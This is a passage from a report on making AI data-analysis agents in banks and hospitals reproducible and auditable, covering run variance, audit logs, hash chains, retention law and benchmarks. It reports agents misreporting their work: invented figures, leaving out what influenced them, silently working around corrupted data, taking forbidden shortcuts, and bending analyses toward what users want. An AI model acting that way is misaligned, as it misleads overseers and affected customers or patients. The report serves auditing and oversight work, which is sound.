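A bank that runs its agent every month needs it to work every time. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k runs succeed is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has about a 43% chance of completing eight runs without a failure. For a 90% chance of 12 successful monthly runs, the agent would have to succeed about 99.1% of the time.

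Developers often report the chance of at least one success in k attempts instead. For the same agent, that chance is more than 99.99% with eight attempts. Cui and Alexander point out that this measure suits programming, where an automatic test can pick out the attempt that works. No such test is available when an agent predicts which customers will default, so a bank with eight different lists can't tell which one to use.

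The formula assumes that failures occur at random. Suppose instead that an agent always fails on the same 10% of cases and always succeeds on the rest. Its success rate is still 90%, but it passes all eight runs on 90% of cases rather than the 43% the formula gives. The bank would then fix those cases or stop using the agent for them, whereas random failures call for a check on every run. To tell the two patterns apart, a tester has to run each case repeatedly and report the results for each one.

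The number of runs also affects how consistent an agent appears. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. Khatchadourian's older study used three runs for some models and eight for others, so its figures are not a fair basis for ranking the models.

### Many analysts, one dataset

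Human experts disagree too. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In a 2024 study by Menkveld and colleagues, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about a market. The spread in results between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

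Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave a similar task to 150 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trading records for a large US stock fund, about 7 billion rows, and tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, while the human study took roughly 27 years of work.

One hypothesis concerned trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both measures are reasonable, and when share prices rise, dollar volume can grow even as the number of shares traded falls. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between agents, so those that made the same choice got nearly the same number.

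Gao and Xiao then tried to reduce the disagreement among the agents. Each agent revised its work after receiving written reviews from other AI reviewers. Many changed their measures, but the spread of results hardly changed. When the agents instead saw the five top-rated reports, the spread within the measures they converged on fell by 80% to 99%. Much of this convergence was copying. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A bank that lets its agents read one another's work should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

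Agents may also agree because they share a habit. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the method based on relative changes that 58% of the human teams chose, although the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. In another test, 34 of 35 OpenAI Codex agents measured volume in shares. Their results on volume were close together, and a bank using only those agents might never have learned that measuring it in dollars reverses the answer.

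The user can also influence the result. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, agents given the strongest instruction to find support for a hypothesis did so 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible, depending on the dataset. Removing invalid runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. Describing the hypothesis as plausible had a modest effect. So a card manager who mentions that limit cuts probably reduce losses may do little harm, but one who keeps asking for evidence of this may well get an analysis that supports it.

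Precise instructions seem to make an agent's analysis more reproducible. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. The test covered one method on one well-known dataset, but the result supports the British supervisor's emphasis on documentation that an expert can follow.

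However, no specification covers everything. *ForkSCOPE* notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran's agents did not fit the researchers' predefined categories, and that one such choice could change a conclusion. In the skin-lesion experiment, agents' results varied much more than those of expert programs, which also suggests that instructions alone are not enough.

### What pinning, replay and frozen code secure

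Version pinning means asking the provider for one dated release of a model instead of the latest. It guards against ordinary updates. Han sent 32 cases to four successive releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release reproduced all the original decisions, but agreement later fell to 29 of 32. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The set of changed cases differed between the third and fourth releases, so a bank could not have used one update to predict which old decisions the next would change.

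Pinning a model does not keep the provider's servers unchanged or an old release available. In Han's tests, a pinned model on a provider's servers departed from its usual decision once in 320 runs, while a small model on a local machine never did. One deviation is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that pinning does not guarantee the same decision every time. The provider can also withdraw settings. Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set the temperature to zero, so a bank that relied on this setting can't use it with the newer model. A bank can avoid both problems by keeping its own copy of a model with downloadable weights, but it must then run the model itself and preserve compatible hardware and software.

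Record-and-replay stores what the model wrote and what each tool returned. Playing back the record shows what happened, even after the vendor has retired the model. But it cannot show that the agent would do the same again, because playback does not run the model or the tools again.

To test that, Khatchadourian separates two kinds of rerun. In a live rerun, the agent queries the real systems again, so a different result may come from the agent or from changed data. In a controlled replay, the tester freezes the tools' responses and runs the agent again, which isolates the agent's own variation. But the agent may request data it did not request before, such as February balances when the original run covered only March, and the saved responses will not include them. The bank therefore needs a frozen copy of the database as well as the old responses, and it must reset that copy between runs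 if the agent can change it.

With frozen code, the bank reruns one tested script instead of using the language model each time. This is the most dependable way to get identical numbers, provided the bank also saves the software libraries, any random seeds and the data.

A bank must also save the fitted model. Han fitted a simple credit model, then refitted it with the same code and more data. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but 23 of 1,937 decisions did, because those applicants' scores were close to a threshold. When Han kept the old model, it returned its original score every time. A bank that saved only the fitting code and the latest data could not have reproduced all the earlier decisions.

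A frozen script can also become wrong while remaining repeatable. If a ward's code changes in the hospital database, last year's script will leave out that ward's patients every night. A competent agent doing the analysis afresh might notice the change. And if the script sends doctors' notes to a language model to extract facts, the results of that step can still vary between runs, even if the hospital carefully preserves everything else.

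### Can a consistent agent be consistently wrong?

An agent's analysis can be reproduced. In Han's paper, for example, a small language model at temperature zero assessed 32 real credit applications five times each, and its decisions and records were identical, word for word, every time. But it approved all 32 applicants, so it was not assessing credit. An earlier credit model had refused 12 of them, though it was not necessarily right about all 12.

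Another of Han's tests shows, without relying on an outside standard, that a consistent system can still be wrong. A single agent and a chain of ten agents, both at temperature zero, each made the same decision on a case every time, but they disagreed with each other on 16 of the 32 cases. If each case had one right decision, at least one of the two systems was wrong in each of those 16.

A bank should report consistency alongside accuracy and check that the agent still distinguishes between cases. Consistency is useful even when the result is wrong. If a faulty join in a frozen script doubles some balances, the bank can reproduce the error, correct the script and identify every affected customer. An error that appears in only one of 12 runs is much harder to trace.

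Some variation may also be useful. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times, with models from at least two providers, and looking at the whole distribution of results. Bertran and colleagues argue similarly. A single run hides how much its answer depends on choices that another reasonable analyst would have made differently. *ForkSCOPE* describes Miao and colleagues' "agentic bootstrap", which estimates this extra uncertainty from the choices that agents recorded.

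The bank could run the credit-limit agent ten times on the same data and count how many times it lists each account for a cut. An account listed all ten times is a robust candidate, at least by the agent's methods. If an account is listed only six times, its selection depends on choices the bank has not settled, and the bank could leave its limit alone or have a person review it.

Repeating runs is an inefficient way to find those choices, because many agents repeat the same analysis and they can all miss the same alternative. Gao and Xiao therefore used three agents. One listed the reasonable choices in a published study, another rejected the invalid ones, and the third ran combinations of the rest. Across ten studies, the agents produced 1,755 estimates at a median cost of $56 per study. In one study, the published conclusion held in 58% of analyses that used the original definition of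 the outcome but only 2% of those that used an alternative.

Such percentages depend on which choices the agents list, and they count each combination equally although some may be better than others, so they are not probabilities that a conclusion is true. Averaging can also mislead, because an average of the dollar and share results for trading volume would describe neither measure. The bank would do better to decide which question it is asking, choose the measure that answers it and then keep the method fixed. It should set the number of runs and the rule for combining them before it sees any results, because a manager with ten lists could otherwise pick the most convenient one.

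## What must be recorded so that an outsider can check the work?

An outsider checking an agent's decision needs the data, instruction, model version and code behind it, the policy that applied, and the approval someone gave. The records must also link these items and show whether anyone has altered them. US law requires banks and hospitals to keep parts of such a record, but rarely requires them to create a full one.

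### Questions about one credit limit

Suppose the credit-limit agent listed a customer in March, the bank cut that customer's limit from $5,000 to $3,000, and an auditor asks about it two years later. By then the balances have changed, the vendor may have retired the language model, and the officer who approved the list may have left. The auditor's questions determine what the bank should have kept:

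| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What data did the agent use? | A dated copy of the tables, including this customer's values |
| Which model produced the result? | The language model's release and settings, and the fitted risk model |
| What was the agent told to do? | The full instruction and any documents it retrieved |
| What did it run? | The code, software versions, errors and retries |
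| Which policy applied? | The policy's text, version and dates in force |
| Who approved the cut? | The person, the time, what they saw and any conditions |
| What happened next? | The change in the card system and the letter to the customer |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar investigation at an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The investigators need the model version, prompt templates and settings in use that day, and the authorisation for any emergency fixes. According to the paper, this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails in many real deployments.

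*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) points out that an agent can take the expected action while relying on a draft policy or an expired waiver. A log showing that the agent opened "card risk policy" would not reveal this. The bank needs to record which version of the policy the agent relied on and whether it was in force, and to distinguish that version from documents the agent only retrieved.

Records of approvals also need to show how closely someone reviewed the work. In a second scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, clinicians use an AI assistant to draft visit notes, and a hospital later finds that patients' follow-up was delayed. Investigators want to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with few or no edits. For the bank, the equivalent would be how many accounts the officer opened before approving the list.

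If several agents share the work, the bank also has to record what each one passed to the next. In Han's example, one agent summarises an applicant's file and leaves out an important detail about income. The agent that makes the decision never receives that detail, so its records cannot show that it was left out.

### A sample trace

A shortened trace of the March run might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Recorded by | Event |
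|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00 | Scheduler | Started the run with instruction 7, a dated language model release and policy 4.2 |
| 2 | 02:01 | Database | Returned 100,000 accounts from the 2 March copy |
| 3 | 02:03 | Agent | Filled 6,210 blank incomes with the median; considered dropping those accounts |
| 4 | 02:09 | Code runner | Ran script 88 and saved the fitted model |
| 5 | 02:10 | Code runner | Listed 5,000 accounts with a predicted risk above 8%; account 4471 scored 13% |
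| 6 | 10:42 | Approval system | Credit officer opened 150 accounts, removed 12 and approved 4,988 |
| 7 | 11:00 | Card system | Changed 4,987 limits; one change failed |

If account 4471 belongs to the customer, the auditor can check whether the income was blank, rerun the saved model with the correct income and see whether the risk stays above 8%. The auditor can also see that the officer looked at only 3% of the accounts.

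The full trace would attach the query, script and list to these entries, or point to where the bank stores them. Ojewale and colleagues propose that every entry have the same fields. These would include the entry's identifier, time, system, actor and event type, along with identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Each entry would also have space for details and codes that help reveal tampering. They would record approvals, waivers and formal statements of compliance in the same log as technical events, so an auditor can see whether an approval came before or after the change it covered.

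*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for logging among several parties. Agent developers would build logs that capture tool calls, results and the reasoning behind plans, including rejected plans. The bank or hospital using the agent would configure and protect the logs, and whoever coordinates several agents would keep their records consistent. Recording rejected plans matters in data analysis because an agent might fit 100 models and report only one.

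### Data lineage and trace formats

Data lineage is the history of where data came from and what people or programs did to it. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general model of data lineage called PROV. The model has three kinds of element: entities, which are things such as tables or lists; activities, which happen to entities; and agents, which are the people, organisations or software responsible for activities.

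PROV connects these elements with standard relations. In the March run, the scoring activity *used* the 2 March table and script 88. The list *was generated by* that activity. The activity *was associated with* the AI agent, which *acted on behalf of* the bank's credit department.

An auditor can follow these links backwards from the customer's place on the list to the table it came from. The bank can also follow them forwards, so if it discovers that the 2 March table contained outdated incomes, it can find every list and letter that depended on the table without reopening unrelated decisions.

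PROV has no specific categories for a language model's prompts and responses. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension described in *Operational Identity* (2026), adds them, along with categories for decisions and interactions between agents.

Engineers more often use trace formats designed for debugging software. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, divides a run into spans, each covering one operation such as a database query. Each span records when the operation started and ended, and links to the span that called it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record of one agent delegating to another that also includes both agents' identities, the permissions used and the outcome. An auditor can then tell, for example, which agent asked for a deletion and whether it had permission.

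Spans and lineage complement each other, since spans record which operation called which, and when, while lineage records which data each result depends on. A record in a standard format can still be incomplete. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI have treated the text of prompts and outputs as optional, partly because it can be sensitive, so a bank could follow them and still have no record of the instruction its agent received.

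### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A log is weak evidence if the people under investigation can rewrite it. A hash chain makes edits easier to detect by giving each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry's data and the previous entry's hash.

In a toy version, the starting code is 1. For each new entry, the system multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the number in the entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new code.

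| Entry | Number | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent read accounts | 1,200 | 31 × 1 + 1,200 = 1,231 | 234 |
| 2. Agent listed accounts | 60 | 31 × 234 + 60 = 7,314 | 335 |
| 3. Officer approved accounts | 60 | 31 × 335 + 60 = 10,445 | 475 |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 from 60 to 45 to hide 15 of the accounts the agent listed. The auditor recalculates the entry's code, gets 320 instead of the stored 335, and knows that something has changed. If that person also replaces 335 with 320, the auditor finds the mismatch at entry 3, where the code should now be 10 but the log still has 475.

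Real systems use much stronger hashes than the toy version, in which replacing 60 with 1,057 would go unnoticed. The software by Ojewale and colleagues uses SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code from the whole text of an entry and the previous code. SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to find a different entry with the same code.

An editor who controls the whole log can still recalculate every later code. The altered chain would end in 10 and pass every internal check. Someone could also delete entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain without it. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain reveals whether anyone has cut the log short, but an auditor can detect missing final entries this way only by knowing what the final code should be. The bank can solve both problems by regularly sending the latest code to an outside party. If that party holds 475,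 neither the altered chain, which ends in 10, nor the shortened one, which ends in 335, will match. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamping services for this purpose.

A chain cannot reveal events that were never logged. If the agent makes 14 database queries and the logging software captures only 12, the chain protects an incomplete record. The auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the trace with a log the agent does not control, such as the database's own query log.

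A chain also preserves entries whether they are true or false. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) proposes cryptographically signing each tool call and decision, which helps show who wrote an entry. But an agent that holds the signing key can sign a false statement. It is safer for the database or code runner to sign its own entries.

### Why an agent's account is not evidence

In the sample trace, entry 3 is the only one the agent wrote. An auditor can confirm from the code that the agent filled the blank incomes, but the only evidence that it considered dropping those accounts is its own statement. The auditor should treat that statement as a lead to follow up.

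*Correct Is Not Governed* requires independently checkable evidence that every obligation has been completed, and an agent's own report that it has finished is never sufficient. If a hospital's agent reports that it sent 40 names to the nurses, the evidence is the list in the nurses' system. The telephone log would show whether anyone called the patients.

The rule is justified, given the invented figures in the skin-lesion experiment and how often language models leave out what influenced them. An agent's account may still be true, but an auditor cannot tell from the account alone.

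Han uses a simple formula to show why more records may not help. It defines explainability as the share of important steps the record covers multiplied by how faithfully the record reflects what happened. If a bank's records cover 90% of the steps and their faithfulness is 0.3, explainability is 0.27. Covering every step raises it only to 0.30, whereas doubling faithfulness instead raises it to 0.54. The formula is a definition rather than an experimental finding, and faithfulness is hard to score, but it suggests that a bank should replace agents' statements with independent records before it collects more statements.

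### How long the law requires records

US retention periods depend on the type of organisation and record:

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, lenders | Recorded information about adverse action on a consumer's account | 25 months after the notice |
| Regulation Z, lenders | Evidence of compliance with most credit disclosure rules | 2 years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, broker-dealers | Daily record of trades and certain other core records | 6 years |
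| SEC Rule 17a-4, broker-dealers | Business communications and internal audit working papers | 3 years |
| HIPAA audit controls, healthcare | Activity in systems that hold electronic patient data | None stated |
| FDA Part 11, drug and device work | Changes to required electronic records | As long as the underlying record |

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, part of Regulation B, requires the bank to keep any recorded information about the credit-limit cut for 25 months after telling the customer. An auditor who arrives after 24 months therefore has one month before the bank may discard the records. The bank must keep them longer if it knows it is under investigation or has been sued.

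A customer can sue much later than that. The Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) describes an increase in the time limit from two years to five. A bank could therefore lawfully delete the trace almost three years before a lawsuit, so it would be sensible to keep records of adverse decisions for at least five years.

Regulation B also requires the bank to keep what it recorded, but does not require it to record every step. When a system decides applications mechanically, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* allows a lender to keep only the information it entered. That makes sense for a fixed scorecard, which can process the same information again. If an agent writes a new program each month, the lender would also need the old program to reproduce a decision.

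The CFPB's *§ 1026.25 Record retention* sets the two-year period in Regulation Z, but lets enforcement agencies require longer.

#### Broker-dealers

The eCFR's *§ 240.17a-4 Records to be preserved by certain exchange members* requires firms that trade securities for themselves or others to be able to produce electronic records for examiners immediately. Firms can either store records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, or use a system that logs every change and can recreate the original. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added the second option so that firms could use their ordinary business systems, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023).

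The change log must cover the required daily record of trades but not every update during the day, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). The log may therefore not have to include an agent's intermediate calculations, even if the final record depends on them.

The rule's requirements for reports of unusual activity in customer accounts would also suit agents well. Firms must keep these reports for 18 months or be able to produce them on request. If a computer system has changed so much that a firm cannot reproduce an old report, the firm must provide the parameters used to generate it. For an agent, the equivalent would be its instruction, code, data and model version.

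#### Healthcare

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient data. The eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* also requires a unique identifier for each user and allows access only to people and software programs with permission. The hospital should give its follow-up agent its own account, because if the agent logs in as a nurse, the access log will attribute the agent's actions to that nurse.

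HHS's *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017) describes audit trails as covering the activity of applications as well as users, so the description fits an AI agent. HIPAA's section on audit controls sets no retention period. Elsewhere, HIPAA requires hospitals to keep for six years their written policies and records of actions that the security rule says they must document, but it doesn't clearly state whether this applies to raw access logs.

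The US health department has proposed strengthening HIPAA's security rule, but it now projects final action in July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The earlier target was May 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that the new date is only a projection.

Under Part 11 of the FDA's regulations, companies that keep required drug or device records electronically must use secure, time-stamped audit trails, and a new entry may not obscure the old one. If an agent corrects a laboratory value in a drug trial, the original value must remain visible.

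### Who checks, and what access do they need?

Internal auditors work for the bank but should not report to the team that built the agent. They need to search all the agent's runs, read the approvals, and rerun saved code on saved data. If the agent's team picks the runs they inspect, they may see only the good ones.

An outside auditor needs much the same evidence, usually as a read-only copy. Ojewale and colleagues suggest exporting selected log entries with their hashes, and logging who looked at them. The auditor can use the hashes to check that nobody altered those entries, but not that the bank included every relevant one. The auditor should therefore see an index of all runs and choose which ones to examine.

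Examiners may need records that an outside company holds, so SEC rules require certain companies that keep broker-dealers' records to promise in writing to help examiners obtain them. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group, wants to abolish these promises. It argues that they hinder the use of cloud services and that the SEC has rarely, if ever, used one to get a firm's records, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. Rare use is weak evidence against the promises, since they would matter most when a firm had failed or refused to cooperate.

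Some vendors offer only black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs and observe outputs. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is too little for a rigorous audit, because there are too many possible inputs to test and auditors can seldom tell from outputs alone why a system failed. They called for white-box access to a model's internal workings, and for "outside-the-box" access to its code, documentation, training data and internal test results. Vendors can reasonably object that this could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model, but Casper and colleagues answer that secure premises, restricted software and legal agreements can reduce those risks.

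The credit-limit auditor needs different evidence depending on how the agent works. If the agent wrote a script that scored the customer, the auditor can trace the score through the script, data and fitted model, and would learn little more from the language model's internals. If the language model graded the customer's file directly, black-box tests cannot rule out every influence on the grade. Even white-box access might not reveal what influenced it, because researchers still find it hard to explain a particular answer from a large model's internal calculations.

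### What can a bank do if the vendor withholds records?

A bank can record everything that passes between its systems and the vendor's, including the prompt, response, tool calls and the model name the vendor reports. Han therefore considers the evidence for an explanation to be largely within the bank's control, unlike the ability to rerun an old model.

Many lenders can depend on the same few suppliers. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 in the six states with the most filings. Two systems accounted for 78% to 90% of the automated credit decisions each year. The data do not show whether lenders could replay old decisions. If they could not, one supplier's update could create the same gap in many lenders' records at once.

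Ojewale and colleagues propose that vendors publish signed references to their private records, along with basic facts such as the model version. An auditor could then confirm that the bank used the version the vendor had tested, without seeing the vendor's confidential data. The references help establish identity and timing, but the auditor still has to trust the tests or inspect them separately.

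### Logging and privacy

A complete trace of the hospital's follow-up agent would contain a second copy of many patients' records, including those of patients the agent left off its list. More staff might have access to this copy, and it could be stolen. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping metadata rather than raw text where possible, removing sensitive details and placing fuller logs under stricter controls. They also warn against using the logs to monitor workers.

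Removing details can destroy evidence, though. If a language model read patients' names and the log omits them, an auditor cannot test whether the names affected its answers. Replacing each value with its hash doesn't always protect privacy. There are only about 40,000 possible birth dates in 110 years, so a computer can hash them all and find the match almost instantly. Adding a random value before hashing prevents this as long as the random value stays secret.

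Keeping audit records for a long time can conflict with EU data-protection law. Organisations may not keep personal data longer than necessary, and people can sometimes demand its deletion. There are exceptions for legally required records and for legal claims, but possible future usefulness is not a sufficient reason to keep data. Deleting an entry from a hash-chained log would also break the chain.

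A hospital can store patient data separately and put only a protected hash and a pointer in the log, so that deleting the data when the retention period ends doesn't break the chain. Alternatively, it can encrypt each patient's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the period ends. In both cases the auditor can still see that the agent read a record at a certain time, but can no longer check what the record contained.

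So choosing a retention period means trading privacy against accountability, however the log is designed. For the credit-limit agent, the bank could reasonably keep the data behind each limit cut until the customer can no longer sue, then delete it. For accounts that the agent read but did not change, the bank could delete the data sooner, provided it first completed any fairness tests that needed the data.

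### Logs that nobody can read

If a large hospital's agents made 5,000 runs a day with 200 events each, they would produce a million log entries. Reading those entries at five seconds each would take about 174 people eight hours. Broker-dealers already complain about storing and reviewing "vast quantities of low-value data" (SIFMA, *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements*). SIFMA represents the firms that bear the cost, but the problem it describes is real.

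Han's theory helps to show how much a record needs. To reconstruct a decision, the retained record must satisfy

H(record) ≥ H(process | decision)

Here H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the process that remains once the decision is known. If the agent could have used any of 24 methods, all equally likely given the decision, the record needs at least log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, to identify the method. A million routine status messages would easily exceed that size and could still contain no information about the method. Han notes that the condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the stored information has to be about the process.

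A bank could therefore save storage by discarding status messages and keeping every analytic choice, but it would have to know which choices matter before anyone disputes a decision. It can guard against missing one by keeping the complete code for each run, which takes little storage and contains many choices that nobody thought to list.

Software can do much of the review. Fixed rules can check that every limit change follows an approval, that the policy was in force, and that the trace matches the database's own log. These checks are fast and repeatable, but they find only the problems someone anticipated. A language model can also read the trace and look for less predictable problems, such as an exclusion that contradicts the instruction.

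Automated reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose one run in 1,000 has a serious fault, and a reviewer catches 90% of faulty runs but wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 runs, it would catch nine of the ten faulty ones and raise about 200 false alarms. Only about one alert in 23 would be genuine, and staff could soon start dismissing alerts. A reviewer built on the same language model as the agent may also miss the same problems the agent misses, and text in the trace could mislead it.

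People therefore still need to read a random sample, including runs that the software passed. If they thoroughly examine a sample of 60 runs and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all runs are faulty. A sample this size is useful for judging the agent's general quality, but it would probably miss a fault that affects one run in 1,000. For decisions that harm particular people, the bank should also examine the full trace whenever a customer complains.

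## What do general-purpose agents provide today, and what is missing?

General-purpose agents can now do much of a data analysis, but a bank or hospital that buys one usually gets little evidence that the agent treats groups fairly or gives the same result twice. The newest agents break fewer rules than those of 2024 and estimate their own accuracy better, but their results still vary between runs. Most data analysis benchmarks score the final answer and measure few or none of the four properties: fairness, explainability, reproducibility and auditability.

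### What 45 research agents could do

Rahman and colleagues searched for papers from 2023 to 2025 on agents that analyse data. They found 587, kept about 200 after screening titles and abstracts, and read those in full, which left 45 agents. To qualify, an agent had to rely on a language model for its reasoning, work with structured data or code, and support at least one of the six stages of an analysis. The researchers recorded which stages each agent covered, along with its planning, data types, tools, training and safeguards.

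In their table, 38 of the 45 agents help to explore or plot data, six interpret results, and only one, DS-Agent, covers deployment and monitoring. In the text, they also credit AutoML-Agent with deployment. None of the 45 detects changes in incoming data or retrains its models in response, which the credit-limit agent would need to do as customers' finances change. The agents that interpret results mostly describe patterns in the data. They don't calculate how much each input contributed to a prediction, so a lender could not use them to find the reasons for an adverse action notice.

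The survey's table lists trust and safety mechanisms as "None" for 24 of the 45 agents, or 53%, and most of the others have some safeguard, such as human approval or automatic checks on code. The survey's claim that over 90% of the agents lack explicit trust and safety mechanisms therefore holds only on a strict reading. Rahman and colleagues later apply the 90% figure specifically to security, privacy and compliance, which fits the table better. The table is still discouraging on the four properties. It lists bias checks for one agent, explanations for three, and audit logs for none.

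Most of these agents are research prototypes, and a researcher demonstrating a new charting method has little reason to build an audit log. The survey is therefore better evidence of what researchers have worked on than of what a bank can buy in late 2026.

### What has improved since

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general tasks, such as finding facts online and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

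Rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission, were much less common with the newest models. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Most models also handled failed tools and changed formats well, so a current agent would probably not fail just because a bank's database returned its columns in a different order.

Consistency improved much less. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, Rabanser and colleagues score its consistency on that task as

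(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Succeeding in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Every model scored low, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, although the latest models were somewhat better.

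Finance tests show a similar trade-off. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that in Khatchadourian's reruns, small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate. Leading models were 50% to 96% repeatable, with varying accuracy, and no model did well on both.

Recent models' confidence in their own answers is better calibrated, but that doesn't necessarily help a bank decide which results to check. An agent that is right about 80% of accounts and reports 80% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but the bank can't use that confidence to tell which accounts it got wrong. To be useful for this, the agent has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that models had generally improved at this on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the most recent models were worse.

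None of these tasks was a full data analysis, and newer models have come out since. *DSAEval* (2026), which tests agents on real data-science problems, found that they handled tables and routine work well but struggled with unstructured data and complex modelling. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) gave agents corrupted biological data. Some agents didn't detect the corruption, and others reported it but carried on with a different analysis or replacement data. In one task, the agent correctly stopped. If a bank's agent found a damaged income column and worked around it without reporting it, the resulting list of credit-limit cuts could still look normal.

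### What benchmarks measure

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is an influential test built from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The agent submits a file of predictions, and the grader checks whether its score would have won a medal against the human competitors. In small competitions, the top 40% win at least bronze. The best agent in the original test won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% when it had eight attempts and needed only one to succeed.

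Those results are two years old, but the scoring rule still matters because developers use MLE-bench to promote new agents. An agent can win a medal with code nobody can follow, or with a model that works badly for one group of patients. Richter and colleagues point out that 14 of the 75 competitions are medical, but that these often lack the data needed to assess fairness. The skin cancer competition, for example, has no skin-tone labels.

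*Benchmarking Data Science Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DSEval, a set of 825 problems. Its software checks the agent's answers and also whether the agent changed data it should have left alone. In one example, an agent answering a question about national populations also altered the original table. Such a change causes no error message, but every later step uses the wrong data.

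Rahman and colleagues report that this kind of silent corruption caused up to 27% of failures in DSEval, which seems to be a worst case. Zhang and colleagues write that such changes happened sometimes "but not frequently". For CoML, the best agent on most of their problem sets, ignoring these changes would have raised the pass rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. Another agent made them often on one problem set. All the agents in this comparison used GPT-3.5, so none of these figures is a good estimate for a current product.

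DSEval's test of how errors spread may be more useful to a bank. The researchers normally restored the correct data before each new problem. When they let earlier mistakes carry over, the Jupyter-AI agent's pass rate fell from 78.6% to 55.1% on one problem set, while CoML's stayed the same. Nobody restores the correct data between steps in a real analysis, so a score from isolated problems can greatly overstate how well an agent will perform.

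#### Scoring the investigation as well as the answer

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases drawn from real hospital records. One question is whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent can answer yes or no, or say that data are missing or that the evidence is medically ambiguous. It must cite the records and clinical policies it relied on, and the test environment logs every search and calculation.

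Clinicians also listed the required steps and forbidden shortcuts for each type of question. One forbidden shortcut is to treat the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. The systems, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 models, answered 65.3% to 76.1% of cases correctly. Counting only correct answers reached without a forbidden shortcut lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and changed the ranking. A hospital that compared these systems by accuracy alone could therefore choose the wrong one. Every system also too often gave a definite answer when the records did not support one.

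The scores depend heavily on language models. Three AI systems produced most of the reference answers, and GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, graded the steps. In a sample of 70 cases, clinicians agreed with 91% of the reference answers, but they reviewed evidence that the AI systems had selected rather than searching the records themselves. Small differences in score between systems may therefore not be meaningful.

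The three benchmarks cover the four properties very unevenly:

| Benchmark | Fairness | Explainability | Reproducibility | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored, though testers repeat runs and average the results | Not scored, though software searches the logs for cheating |
| DSEval | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Partly: checks for unwanted changes to data |
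| CliniCARE-Bench | Not scored | Partly: checks whether the evidence supports each claim | Scored when testers repeat cases | Scored through citations and logged steps |

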